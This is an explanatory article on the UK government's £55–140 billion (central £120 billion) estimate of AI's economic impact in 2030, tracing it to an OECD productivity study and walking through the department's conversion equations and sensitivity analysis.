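# The UK government's £120 billion estimate of AI's economic impact in 2030: basis and implications

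## What the government said and what £120 billion measures

The UK government estimates that artificial intelligence could raise the country's output in 2030 by between £55 billion and £140 billion, with a central estimate of £120 billion. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave these figures on 26 October 2026 in a written answer to a parliamentary question. The government's earlier AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, said that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030.

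Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow minister for AI, had asked what the "evidential basis" for that older number was and whether the government would publish the analysis behind it (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, question 32092). Narayan replied that the £400 billion came from a 2023 report, which Google had commissioned from the consultancy Public First, and that the analysis was already public. He then cited what he called a more recent government assessment, in which UK productivity could grow faster by between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points thanks to the adoption of AI and investment in data. He described the estimates as "hugely uncertain", but wrote that this would be equivalent to £55–140 billion of extra gross value added in 2030, and that "the central adoption estimate is £120 billion".

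In his reply, given almost in full above, Narayan didn't withdraw the £400 billion figure or call it wrong, and he didn't explain how two figures for the same year could differ more than threefold. He also gave no source for the new range, although a published source existed.

### A figure already a year old

When the press reported the answer in early November, the figure looked like a downgrade. In *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*, published on the technology news site The Next Web, Stan (2026) wrote that the government "now expects" the lower sum. Stan traced the range to the government's own published model, but "now" is misleading because the range had been in official documents for a year.

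The estimate starts from a study that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and policy body whose members are mostly rich countries, published in June 2025. When Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, answered a question about AI and growth on 8 July 2025, he instead cited the International Monetary Fund's estimate of up to 1.5 percentage points of extra productivity a year, as recorded in *Business* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that reprints parliamentary records. By October, the £55–140 billion range had appeared in *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on a scheme to let firms try out AI products under temporarily relaxed regulations. So officials probably converted the OECD's growth rates into pounds that summer or early autumn.

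Soon afterwards, on 17 November 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra gave the same range of £55–140 billion for 2030 when answering for DSIT in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She gave no warning about uncertainty. The lower estimate was therefore public, in a Lords written answer, eleven months before Narayan gave it to Spencer.

DSIT published the calculation on 28 January 2026, near the end of *AI Skills Boost* (2026), a short explainer about a programme to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030. The explainer works through the department's medium scenario and arrives at £117 billion for 2030, which was evidently rounded to £120 billion in the October answer. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026), a policy paper of 8 June 2026, repeated the range and referred readers to the explainer for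 the method.

In October 2026 the government made a late disclosure rather than a cut to its estimate. For the first time, a minister confirmed under direct questioning where the £400 billion came from and gave the two numbers side by side. The action plan deserves less blame because its author, the technology investor Matt Clifford, couldn't have used the estimate in the OECD study, which came out five months later. It is harder to defend the government for letting the £400 billion stand for a year after its own officials had produced a much lower figure.

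The attribution of the estimate also changed. The OECD supplied the growth rates, and DSIT converted them into pounds, adding its own assumptions about how fast the gain arrives. In a footnote to the October 2025 document, DSIT stated that the range "reflects DSIT analysis and assumptions and is not an official OECD estimate". In the web version, which DSIT updated that December, the same footnote cites only the OECD study. A reader of the later version could easily conclude that the OECD had put a sum of money on AI's contribution to the British economy.

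### What kind of number it is

Gross value added (GVA) is the value of what an economy produces minus the value of the inputs used up in producing it. A bakery that buys £40 of flour and electricity and sells £100 of bread has added £60. The total for the whole country is close to gross domestic product (GDP), which also adds taxes on products and subtracts subsidies on them. The UK's GVA in 2024 was about £2,568 billion.

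The OECD's figures are instead for labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour worked. If the bakers learn to make the same bread in less time, their productivity rises, but the bakery's output rises only if they use the time saved to produce more. DSIT applied the productivity gain directly to GVA, with no separate term for hours or jobs. This is right only if people work about as much as they would have otherwise. If AI made each hour 4% more productive but employers cut hours by 4%, output would hardly change.

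The gain of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points adds to the annual growth rate of productivity. If productivity would have grown by 1% a year and AI adds one percentage point, it grows by 2% a year. The growth rate doubles, but after one year the economy is only about 1% larger than it would have been. This difference builds up each year. Economists call the path that output would otherwise have followed the baseline. A level effect is how far output is above the baseline in a given year.

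Suppose an economy produces £100 this year, and that it would grow by 2% a year without AI and by 3% a year with it.

| Year | Output without AI (the baseline) | Output with AI | Extra output in that year | Extra output added up so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | £100.00 | £100.00 | £0.00 | £0.00 |
| 1 | £102.00 | £103.00 | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| 2 | £104.04 | £106.09 | £2.05 | £3.05 |
| 3 | £106.12 | £109.27 | £3.15 | £6.20 |

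The government's £120 billion corresponds to the £3.15 in the example. It is the extra output in one year, 2030, compared with a baseline for the same year. It is not a running total like the £6.20, which covers three years, and the government has published no such total. It is also not the amount by which AI's annual gain grows each year, which in the example is the £1.10 increase between the second year and the third.

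DSIT's baseline for 2030 is £2,840 billion. This is GVA in 2024 plus about 10.6%, the growth that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent fiscal forecaster, expected by 2030. That is roughly 1.7% a year, too little to include inflation, so the £120 billion is best read as in roughly 2024 prices. In the medium scenario, output is 4.1% above the baseline. The range of £55 billion to £140 billion is about 2% to 5% of the baseline.

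The two wrong readings give results far from each other and from the correct one. If AI raised annual output by a further £120 billion each year from 2025 to 2030, output in 2030 would be £720 billion higher, a quarter of the baseline. If £120 billion were the total for those six years, the average gain would be £20 billion a year, or around 0.7% of output, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary revisions to the statistics.

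Ministers and officials have worded the estimate inconsistently, which makes it harder to tell which reading is correct. In the call for evidence, DSIT wrote that AI could add £120 billion to output "each year by 2030". This is true in the sense that a level effect lasts as long as the higher productivity does, but the phrase can also be read as a total of £720 billion. Baroness Lloyd wrote "in 2030" in November 2025. In a further Lords answer of 28 April 2026, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she wrote "by 2030", which could mean a running total.

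In June 2026 Rachel Reeves, then the chancellor, took the same growth range and said it could mean up to £140 billion of additional output by 2035 (*Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*). That figure is for 2030. Under the department's most optimistic scenario, productivity in 2034 would be 13.5% higher than otherwise, and 13.5% of even the smaller 2030 baseline is more than £380 billion. Reeves therefore understated her own government's upper estimate by a wide margin.

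The estimated gain rises from £140 billion to more than £380 billion in four years because the department assumes that firms take up AI slowly at first and much faster later. Only about two fifths of the medium scenario's ten-year gain occurs by 2030, so a small change in the assumed timing would alter the 2030 figure considerably.

The low and high ends of the range, £55 billion and £140 billion, come from scenarios in which AI spreads slowly or rapidly among firms. DSIT attached no probabilities to these scenarios, so we can't tell how likely the true figure is to fall within the range, and it could fall outside it. The central figure is above the midpoint of the range, which is about £98 billion, because the growth rate in the medium scenario, 0.97 percentage points, is much closer to the rapid scenario's 1.27 than to the slow scenario's 0.39. "Central" here means the middle of the three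 scenarios, and DSIT did not say it was the most likely.

### Where "data investment" comes from

Narayan's answer attributed the 0.4 to 1.3 points to "AI adoption and data investment", but the reference to data investment has no obvious source. In January DSIT had attributed the same range to AI adoption alone, and its calculation includes a term for the share of firms using AI but none for data. If someone had since added a gain from data, the range should have risen, but it is unchanged.

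The UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024* (2026) estimated data investment at £287–303 billion in 2024, or 11–12% of GVA. This includes staff time spent collecting raw data, organising it into databases and analysing it. It also includes purchased software, research and development, and even mineral exploration and artistic originals, because the national accounts group these as intellectual property. The total is an estimate of what organisations spent on data, mostly in wages, rather than how much more the economy will produce as a result.

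Adding the two together would not be simple either. The UK government report acknowledges that a measure based on costs misses efficiency gains from automation and AI, and that these gains would lower the measured value of data investment. If an analyst uses an AI tool to finish a report in a day instead of a week, the analyst's productivity rises but the recorded investment falls.

A closer candidate appears in *Data as a strategic asset* by the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. It notes that the government has a separate estimate, linked to the Industrial Strategy, of how much productivity growth could increase through better use of public and private data. Whoever drafted the October answer may have had this estimate in mind. But no published calculation seems to link it to the £55–140 billion, and the unchanged range suggests that the figures were not updated when the wording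 changed. Narayan's last sentence fits this reading, since he called the £120 billion the central "adoption" estimate. It is safest to treat the figure as an estimate of what AI adoption alone could add.

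## How the OECD estimates AI's effect on productivity growth

The growth rates behind the £120 billion come from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, a working paper that four OECD economists, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, published on 30 June 2025. They estimated how much AI could add to labour productivity growth over ten years in the G7, a group of seven large, rich countries that includes the UK. DSIT calls the result an OECD estimate, but the paper doesn't necessarily represent the organisation's official views.

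OECD economists estimated AI's effect on productivity growth by taking the results of experiments on individual workers and scaling them up to whole countries. They couldn't measure the effect from national statistics because few firms yet used AI regularly.

### From one task to one sector

The framework comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Acemoglu treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as drafting a contract or laying bricks. When AI makes some tasks more productive, the economy's productivity rises by roughly the improvement on those tasks multiplied by their share of economic activity. If tasks that make up 10% of the economy become 30% more productive, the whole economy becomes about 3% more productive.

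The shortcut relies on Hulten's theorem, under which the overall effect of a small productivity gain in an efficient economy depends only on the size of the activity where it happens. Workers and machines may move elsewhere afterwards, but moving a few of them adds little because they were already in their most valuable uses. The approximation is less accurate for large gains.

*Miracle or Myth*, a 2024 paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, applied the framework to the United States sector by sector. It estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and 0.25 to 0.6 points to growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The June 2025 paper extended the method to the rest of the G7 and added a faster adoption path.

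For each sector, the calculation is:

TFP gain over ten years = gain per exposed task × share of tasks exposed × increase in the share of firms using AI

"Exposed" tasks are those that AI could help people complete much faster. The last term is an increase because firms that already used AI in 2024 aren't a source of new growth.

In IT services, for example, about 50% of tasks are exposed to AI, a figure that DSIT's *AI adoption plan* for the digital and technologies sector also cites. In the slow scenario, the share of UK firms using AI rises from 5% to 30%, or by 25 percentage points. AI therefore reaches an additional 12.5% of the sector's work (50% × 25%). That work becomes 30% more productive, which raises the sector's TFP by 3.75% over the decade.

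The table repeats the calculation for the other scenarios and for construction, where few tasks are exposed to AI. It uses the ends of the paper's exposure ranges for groups of similar sectors and applies the national adoption rate to both sectors. The results are therefore illustrations rather than the OECD's own sector estimates.

| Scenario | Rise in adoption, 2024–34 | IT services: tasks exposed | IT services: TFP gain | Construction: tasks exposed | Construction: TFP gain |
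|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25 points | 50% | 3.8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Medium | 42 points | 80% | 10.1% | 30% | 3.8% |
| Rapid | 55 points | 80% | 13.2% | 30% | 5.0% |

### The 30% gain per task

Filippucci and colleagues took the 30% from studies that compared people working with and without AI. They cite gains of around 14% in customer service and up to 56% in coding, as well as large improvements in professional writing and business consulting. The best-known studies in these four fields all date from 2023, and they differ a good deal in size and design.

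The customer service result comes from *Generative AI at Work*, in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,179 support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Because agents got the tool at different times, the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the tool resolved 14% more problems per hour. The gain was about a third for novices and almost nothing for the most experienced agents.

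In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang report an online experiment on writing. They asked 453 college-educated professionals to write documents such as press releases and short reports, and gave a randomly chosen half access to ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time, and graders scored their work 18% higher.

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng and colleagues asked 95 programmers to build a simple web server. Those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished in 56% less time. The estimate is very imprecise because the sample was so small, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 89%.

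For the consulting experiment in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 consultants realistic assignments. Consultants using GPT-4 worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. On another assignment, which the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

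Filippucci and colleagues averaged only the most precisely estimated effects, to reduce the risk of relying on experiments where AI happened to work especially well. There are three such effects in their summary and four in the OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of slides for a Berlin conference, but the average is 30% in both. The coding result is probably not among the three, because its interval is wide. The average of the other results above is 26% using the consultants' speed, or 31% using the quality of their work.

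Some of these percentages measure gains in output per hour, such as resolving 14% more problems, while others measure time saved. Someone who needs 40% less time for a task can produce 67% more in an hour, since 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67. Averaging the two kinds of percentage therefore understates the effect on output per hour.

The later paper *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), which updates the US estimates, also points to a higher number. Its supplemental appendix reviews seven studies with an average gain of 37%. That average, too, mixes time savings with output gains. If the UK calculation used 37% instead of 30%, all its results would be about a quarter higher.

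The decision to treat the 30% as a gain in TFP has a larger effect on the results. The authors reason that AI saves capital as well as labour, because an analyst who finishes a report in three hours instead of four also frees a desk and a computer for an hour. That's reasonable for office equipment. But if AI saved only labour, and labour accounted for two thirds of the cost of a task, a 30% gain for the worker would be a TFP gain of only 20%, and every UK result would fall by a third.

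### Which tasks count as exposed

The exposure ratings come from Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, who published *GPTs are GPTs* in *Science* in 2024. They used O*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks. For each task, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time needed without lowering quality. Some tasks met this standard with the model alone, and others only with extra software built around it.

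Exposure is raters' judgement of what AI could do, since nobody timed the tasks. Doing a task in half the time would double output per hour, but the OECD credits tasks rated as doable in half the time with a gain of only 30%. The lower number makes sense if people capture only part of what raters think is possible.

Filippucci and colleagues used two measures of exposure. The baseline measure assumes language models as they were in 2023. The other, called "expanded capabilities", adds software that lets those models do more, such as search a company's records. Neither measure assumes that the underlying models improve.

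The OECD estimates the share of tasks exposed to AI in each sector from the sector's mix of occupations. Exposure is highest in services that depend on specialist knowledge, such as finance, software and law, where 50% to 80% of tasks are exposed, depending on the version. In agriculture, mining and construction, about 10% to 30% of tasks are exposed.

A country's gain therefore depends partly on what it produces. The five most exposed sectors (IT services, telecoms, publishing and media, finance, and professional services) make up around 23% of value added in the UK, compared with about a quarter in the United States and around 15% in Germany, Italy and Japan. The UK does well in the estimates because these sectors make up a relatively large share of its economy and because the authors expect more of its firms to adopt AI.

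### How many firms use AI

The formula assumes that a firm that adopts AI uses it for every exposed task. To make this assumption plausible, Filippucci and colleagues counted only firms that use AI regularly in core business functions, which excludes a firm where someone occasionally drafts an email with ChatGPT. Because this definition is strict, the UK's starting adoption rate is only about 5%, much lower than in surveys that count any use of AI.

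The 5% adoption rate is an estimate, not a survey result. National statistical offices ask about AI in different ways, and the authors judged that the figures for the UK and Japan were missing or too different from the others to use. They estimated adoption in these two countries with a regression, a statistical formula that relates adoption to digital infrastructure, skills and the mix of sectors. So 5% is the rate one would expect in a country with the UK's characteristics. DSIT read this rate, and the three for 2034, off a chart in the paper.

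From there, adoption follows an S-shaped path, rising slowly at first, then speeding up, and levelling off when most potential users have the technology. The OECD modelled the paths on earlier technologies, measuring adoption from the point when each technology became easy to use. For computers that was the launch of the IBM PC, and for AI it was the launch of ChatGPT.

The slow path is based on electricity, whose adoption rose by 23 percentage points over ten years. The medium path is based on computers and the internet, whose adoption rose by 40 points, and the rapid path on mobile phones, whose adoption rose by 60. When these paths are adjusted for the UK, AI adoption reaches about 30%, 47% and 60% of firms by 2034.

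Mobile phones are a questionable model for the rapid path because the OECD's mobile phone data are for individuals, while its electricity data are for businesses, according to its slides. A person can buy a phone in an afternoon, but a firm that puts AI into its core work has to change procedures, train staff and connect the tool to its own data. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the OECD's work, describes this kind of adoption as costly for firms and notes that it is progressing slowly even in advanced economies. However, the OECD's slides also show that the price of using AI models is falling rapidly, as the price of earlier digital technologies did.

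An error in the starting adoption rate can grow a lot over ten years. The usual S-shaped curve is the logistic curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows by a constant factor each year. If the curve levels off at 100%, going from 5% to 47% in ten years means that this ratio grows about 17-fold. With the same growth, a country that starts at 3% reaches 34%, and one that starts at 8% reaches 59%. The UK's medium result would then be about 0.7 or 1.2 percentage points a year, respectively, instead of 0.97. The starting rate comes from a regression on other countries' data, so an error of two or three percentage points wouldn't be surprising.

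### From sectors to the whole economy

To get a national figure, the authors weight each sector's gain by its share of value added and add up the results. The five most exposed sectors gain the most, but they make up 23% of the economy, so they can't account for most of the total. Even if AI could help with 80% of their tasks, these sectors would add only about 2.3% to the UK's TFP over ten years in the medium scenario (23% of 10.1%).

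The sum is a gain in TFP, and the published UK results are for labour productivity, which is higher. When TFP rises, each machine and building also produces more, so investing in new ones becomes more profitable. Firms then add capital until it is back in its old proportion to output, and workers with more capital produce more. Under standard assumptions:

labour productivity growth = TFP growth ÷ labour's share of income

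With a labour share of two thirds, this means multiplying TFP growth by 1.5. The two ranges in *Miracle or Myth* differ by about that factor. If the UK estimate uses the same factor, its medium result of 0.97 points consists of about 0.65 points from AI itself and 0.32 points from the extra investment that follows. A third of the gain would then depend on firms investing more within the decade.

The medium scenario also implies that TFP rises by about 6.5% over ten years. The top five sectors supply at most 2.3 percentage points of this, so nearly two thirds of the gain has to come from the rest of the economy, including shops, schools, hospitals and factories.

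Economists disagree about the right multiplier. Boston Consulting Group's *AI Productivity Model Methodology*, which adapts the OECD's method to estimate the effect in the UK, uses a labour share of 0.57 from Acemoglu's work on AI-exposed tasks. This gives a multiplier of 1.75, which would make the OECD's medium result about 1.1 points.

#### When some sectors fall behind

Adding up the gains in each sector can overstate total productivity growth if some sectors improve much faster than others. The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that fast-improving sectors tend to shrink as a share of the economy as their output gets cheaper, while slow-improving ones like health care and education take up more of it. Average growth then moves towards that of the slow sectors.

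Computer manufacturing is an extreme example. Slides on *Miracle or Myth* by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) show that TFP in the US computer and electronics industry rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of value added fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) estimates that this process took 20 percentage points off cumulative TFP growth across the US economy between 1948 and 2014.

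A toy economy shows when the effect matters. Half of the workers provide legal advice, half provide care, and customers always want equal amounts of both. AI makes the lawyers 10% more productive and does nothing for the carers. The weighted sum gives a gain of 5%. If some lawyers can become carers, the economy can produce 4.8% more of both, which is almost the same. But if nobody can change jobs, the economy produces 10% more legal advice and no more care, and the gain is zero because customers have no use for the extra advice.

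If AI doubled the lawyers' productivity, the weighted sum would be 50%, but the true gain would be only 33%, even with workers free to move. The weighted sum is therefore less accurate when the gain in one sector is larger.

*Miracle or Myth* uses a model of many sectors that buy from one another. The model includes an effect that works against the Baumol effect, since cheaper legal or IT services also lower costs for the firms that use them. The Baumol effect was largest under the assumptions that customers barely respond to lower prices and that workers and capital can't move between sectors. In the 2026 update, it stayed small when either assumption was relaxed enough.

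The UK results probably include no deduction for it. The OECD paper describes them as the product of gain, exposure and adoption. BCG, which added up sectors in the same way, lists fixed sector weights among the limits its model shares with the OECD paper. With gains of around 10% in the most affected sectors, this omission shouldn't matter much unless workers find it very hard to change jobs.

### The three UK results

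DSIT gives the UK results to two decimal places. The last column shows the same results compounded over ten years.

| Scenario | AI capabilities | UK firms using AI in 2034 | Added to labour productivity growth each year | Labour productivity gain by 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2023 language models | 30% | 0.39 points | 4.0% |
| Medium | 2023 models plus added software | 47% | 0.97 points | 10.1% |
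| Rapid | 2023 models plus added software | 60% | 1.27 points | 13.5% |

Despite their names, the slow, medium and rapid scenarios differ in more than how fast firms adopt AI. Adoption is the only difference between the medium and rapid scenarios, and both the rise in adoption and the annual gain are 1.31 times as large in the rapid one. But the annual gain in the medium scenario is 2.5 times that in the slow one, while the rise in adoption is only about 1.7 times as large. The remaining factor of roughly 1.5 comes from the medium scenario's added assumption that extra software exposes more tasks to AI.

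With medium adoption but only 2023 capabilities, AI would raise the UK's annual productivity growth by around 0.65 percentage points. With slow adoption and expanded capabilities, the increase would be nearly 0.6 points. The paper's summary gives neither figure for the UK, but both combinations are at least as plausible as the slow scenario, which pairs the slowest adoption with the weakest AI. Because the bottom of the government's range reflects both slow adoption and weaker AI, attributing it to slow adoption alone overestimates how much depends on persuading firms to use AI.

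The annual figures are averages over the decade, with smaller gains in the early years. Filippucci and colleagues cite estimates that computers and communications technology added about 1 to 1.5 points a year to US labour productivity growth during the boom that began in the mid-1990s. The UK's medium scenario would nearly match the gains from that boom, one of the fastest technology booms on record, and the rapid scenario would fall in the middle of the 1 to 1.5 point range.

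### Can task-level gains be multiplied up to a whole economy?

Researchers tend to test AI on tasks where they expect it to help. Much office work is less self-contained than writing a press release, which has a clear end. The OECD therefore assumed a productivity gain of 30%, although some experiments found over 50%. BCG more cautiously assumed 15% wherever it had no strong evidence for a particular sector. It based that figure on 15 estimates for everyday tasks such as scheduling and email, which ranged from 2.5% to 46%. If 15% were right for the whole economy, the UK's medium result would be about 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.97.

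Finishing a task sooner also doesn't necessarily mean producing more. A lawyer who drafts a contract in half the time may still wait a week for the client's comments. The formula allows for tasks that AI can't speed up, because it counts only the exposed ones, but it assumes each task can speed up independently of the others. It also assumes that people use the time they save productively. The customer service study provides the best evidence that time savings can raise output, because it measured problems solved per hour in a real job over months. It found a 14% gain, less than half the OECD's average.

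The formula also doesn't subtract the cost of subscriptions and computing, or the months firms spend reorganising work. Productivity often took years to respond after earlier technologies spread, because firms first had to change how they worked. The strict definition of adoption partly accounts for this delay, since a firm that regularly uses AI in its core functions has presumably made many of these changes already. But the full 30% may still not arrive in the year a firm first counts as an adopter. *The effects of generative AI on productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship* (Calvino, Reijerink and Samek, 2025), an OECD review of the research, lists AI's long-term effects on businesses among the gaps in the evidence.

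Some simplifications lower the estimate instead. *Miracle or Myth* assumes in two of its three main scenarios that every sector adopts AI at the same rate, but firms with the most to gain will probably adopt first. For example, if two sectors of equal size have exposure of 80% and 20%, and 40% of firms in each adopt AI, it reaches 20% of all work. If adoption is 70% in the more exposed sector and 10% in the other, average adoption is still 40%, but AI reaches 29% of all work. The third scenario lets adoption differ between sectors, but combines this with the conditions that make the Baumol effect worse.

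The OECD estimate leaves out AI's effect on innovation, which is the largest omission that could make it too low. The formula covers people doing existing tasks faster, so AI stops adding to growth once adoption levels off. If AI also helped scientists and engineers make discoveries more quickly, growth could stay higher for much longer, and Filippucci, Gal and Schief say in their slides that long-run growth depends critically on whether this happens. The calculation also excludes any improvement in the underlying models after 2023. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) lists risks that could lower the gain, such as a few firms dominating AI markets or pricing algorithms learning to collude.

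Despite these objections, the method is useful because anyone who disagrees with the result has to name the input they would change, and by how much. But the range of 0.4 to 1.3 points understates the uncertainty, because the OECD varied only adoption and exposure and kept the gain per task at 30% in every scenario. Errors in the inputs also multiply. If the gain, the exposure and the rise in adoption were each 20% too high, the UK result would be 73% too high. If each were 20% too low, the true result would be almost twice the published one.

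## How the department turns growth rates into £120 billion

The OECD's growth rates are ten-year averages, so they give no figure for 2030. Chaar and colleagues explain in a footnote that the framework estimates how much AI changes productivity once the economy has settled, but not how the economy gets there. DSIT therefore had to choose a path itself to estimate the impact in 2030, in the middle of the ten-year period, and it did so with five short equations.

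### The five equations

DSIT works through the medium scenario, in which 5% of firms used AI in 2024 and 47% use it in 2034.

The first equation estimates adoption in 2030. DSIT assumes that the share of firms using AI grows by the same percentage every year, as money does in a savings account with a fixed interest rate. Adoption has to become 9.4 times as large in ten years, which takes growth of about 25% a year. Since 2030 is six years into the ten:

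adoption in 2030 = 5% × (47 ÷ 5)^(6/10) = 19.2%

The second equation compares this with adoption at the end of the decade. DSIT calls the result the adoption adjustment:

adoption adjustment = 19.2% ÷ 47% = 40.8%

The third turns the OECD's yearly average back into a ten-year total, by compounding 0.97% growth over ten years:

productivity gain by 2034 = (1 + 0.97%)^10 − 1 = 10.1%

The fourth assumes that the gain arrives in step with adoption. If firms have reached 40.8% of their 2034 adoption, the economy has 40.8% of its 2034 gain:

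productivity gain in 2030 = 10.1% × 40.8% = 4.1%

The last equation applies that gain to the output expected in 2030:

extra GVA in 2030 = 4.1% × £2,840 billion = £117 billion

Anyone who multiplies the rounded figures will get £116 billion, because DSIT kept the decimals.

The third equation hides a small choice. If the OECD economists got their yearly average by simply dividing a ten-year gain by ten, the gain by 2034 is 9.7% rather than 10.1%, and the result for 2030 is about £112 billion. That is a minor difference compared with what the timing assumption does. DSIT worked out adoption only for 2030, but the same equations give a value for every year:

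| Year | Firms using AI, medium scenario | Output above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.0% | 1.1% |
| 2026 | 7.8% | 1.7% |
| 2028 | 12.3% | 2.6% |
| 2030 | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| 2032 | 30.0% | 6.5% |
| 2034 | 47.0% | 10.1% |

On this path, AI adds about 0.5 percentage points a year to growth between 2024 and 2030 and about 1.4 points a year after that, so few years come close to the OECD's average of 0.97 points. In 2034, AI would add almost 1.9 points, more than the whole economy is expected to grow in a normal year.

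### The slow and rapid cases

DSIT published the inputs for all three scenarios but the full working for only one. Putting the other two scenarios' inputs through the same equations reproduces both ends of the government's range.

| Step | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI in 2024 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Firms using AI in 2034 | 30% | 47% | 60% |
| Growth in adoption each year | 19.6% | 25.1% | 28.2% |
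| Firms using AI in 2030 | 14.7% | 19.2% | 22.2% |
| Adoption adjustment | 48.8% | 40.8% | 37.0% |
| Productivity gain by 2034 | 4.0% | 10.1% | 13.5% |
| Productivity gain in 2030 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Extra GVA in 2030 | £55 billion | £117 billion | £141 billion |

Oddly, the adoption adjustment has the slow scenario reaching 49% of its 2034 adoption by 2030, but the rapid scenario reaching only 37%. This is because adoption starts at 5% in all three scenarios and grows at a constant percentage rate in each, so a higher endpoint puts a larger share of the increase in the last few years. In the rapid scenario, adoption rises by 17 percentage points in the first six years and 38 in the last four.

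This narrows the range for 2030. The gain in the rapid scenario is 3.4 times the gain in the slow one in 2034, but only 2.6 times in 2030. If all three scenarios had reached the same 40.8% of their final adoption by 2030, the range would be about £46 billion to £156 billion instead of £55 billion to £141 billion. The narrowing comes from the shape of the curve that DSIT chose, and nothing in the OECD study implies that the uncertainty about 2030 should shrink in this way.

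AI adoption in 2030 also differs by less than five percentage points between the slow and medium scenarios, at 14.7% and 19.2% of firms. The medium result is still more than twice the slow one, mostly because expanded capabilities make each adopting firm's gain about 1.6 times as large.

Slow adoption with expanded capabilities would give about £90 billion in 2030, while medium adoption with 2023 capabilities would give about £72 billion. Speeding up adoption alone would therefore close less than a third of the gap between £55 billion and £117 billion. The rest depends on developers building the software and on firms finding that it works.

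### What happens when the assumptions change

The table below shows what the estimate would be under other assumptions. These figures are recalculations from DSIT's published inputs, and neither the government nor the OECD has issued them. Each row changes one assumption unless noted.

| Extra GVA in 2030, £ billion | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | 55 | 117 | 141 |
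| The same productivity growth every year | 67 | 169 | 223 |
| Adoption rises in a straight line | 75 | 185 | 242 |
| Adoption follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 59 | 136 | 180 |
| Only adoption after 2024 counts, if the ten-year gain belongs to total adoption | 36 | 87 | 110 |
| Only adoption after 2024 counts, if the ten-year gain belongs to the rise in adoption | 44 | 97 | 120 |
| S-curve, and only adoption after 2024 counts (total adoption version) | 40 | 106 | 148 |
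| Growth forecast of November 2025 | 54 | 116 | 140 |

The rows are not equally plausible, so the medium column's range of £87 billion to £185 billion isn't a confidence interval. The range also understates the uncertainty in the overall estimate, because every row uses the OECD's growth rates unchanged.

#### Timing

The simplest alternative is to skip the adoption adjustment and let productivity grow by an extra 0.97% every year. After six years output would be 6.0% above the baseline, or £169 billion, which is £52 billion more than DSIT's result. Most people would probably calculate this figure if they had only the OECD's headline number. But a constant rate is hard to defend, since it would mean that AI added as much to growth in 2025, when few firms used it in their core work, as it will in 2034. DSIT was right to delay the gains, though how much to delay them is open to argument.

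Straight-line growth in adoption gives the largest figure in the medium column, £185 billion. Adoption would rise by 4.2 percentage points every year and reach 30.2% in 2030, nearly two thirds of the final 47%. But it would almost double in the first year, from 5% to 9.2%, and new technologies rarely spread like that. The straight-line case is mainly useful for showing how much the result depends on the path adoption takes between two fixed endpoints.

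The OECD economists instead projected adoption along S-curves. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), which extends the estimates to all OECD and G20 countries, explains that every country follows a curve of the same shape within a given scenario, and its current adoption rate determines how far along the curve it is.

DSIT kept the endpoints of these curves but replaced the path between them with constant growth of 25% a year. An S-curve is close to constant percentage growth at first, but the difference is substantial by the time nearly half of firms use AI. On an S-curve that starts at 5% of firms, passes through 47% in 2034 and would eventually reach 100%, adoption grows by about 30% in the first year and 17% in the year to 2034. Because both curves start and end at the same points, the S-curve's faster early growth puts it higher in between, at 22.3% of firms in 2030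 rather than 19.2%. Using the S-curve would raise the medium estimate to £136 billion.

DSIT's curve also has no upper limit. If extended past 2034, its medium scenario would have 115% of firms using AI by 2038. The department never used the curve beyond 2034, so this isn't an error in the published figure, but it shows that the curve is a convenient way to fill a gap rather than a description of how firms adopt technology.

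How much an S-curve adds depends on where it levels off, which can't be determined from two points on the curve. If adoption levelled off at 91% of firms, as it does in BCG's UK model, the medium result would be £139 billion. If only 60% of firms ever adopted AI in their core work, the figure for 2030 would be higher, at about £167 billion. Adoption in 2034 is fixed at 47% in both cases, so with a 60% ceiling the curve would already be flattening by then and more of the rise would have to come earlier.

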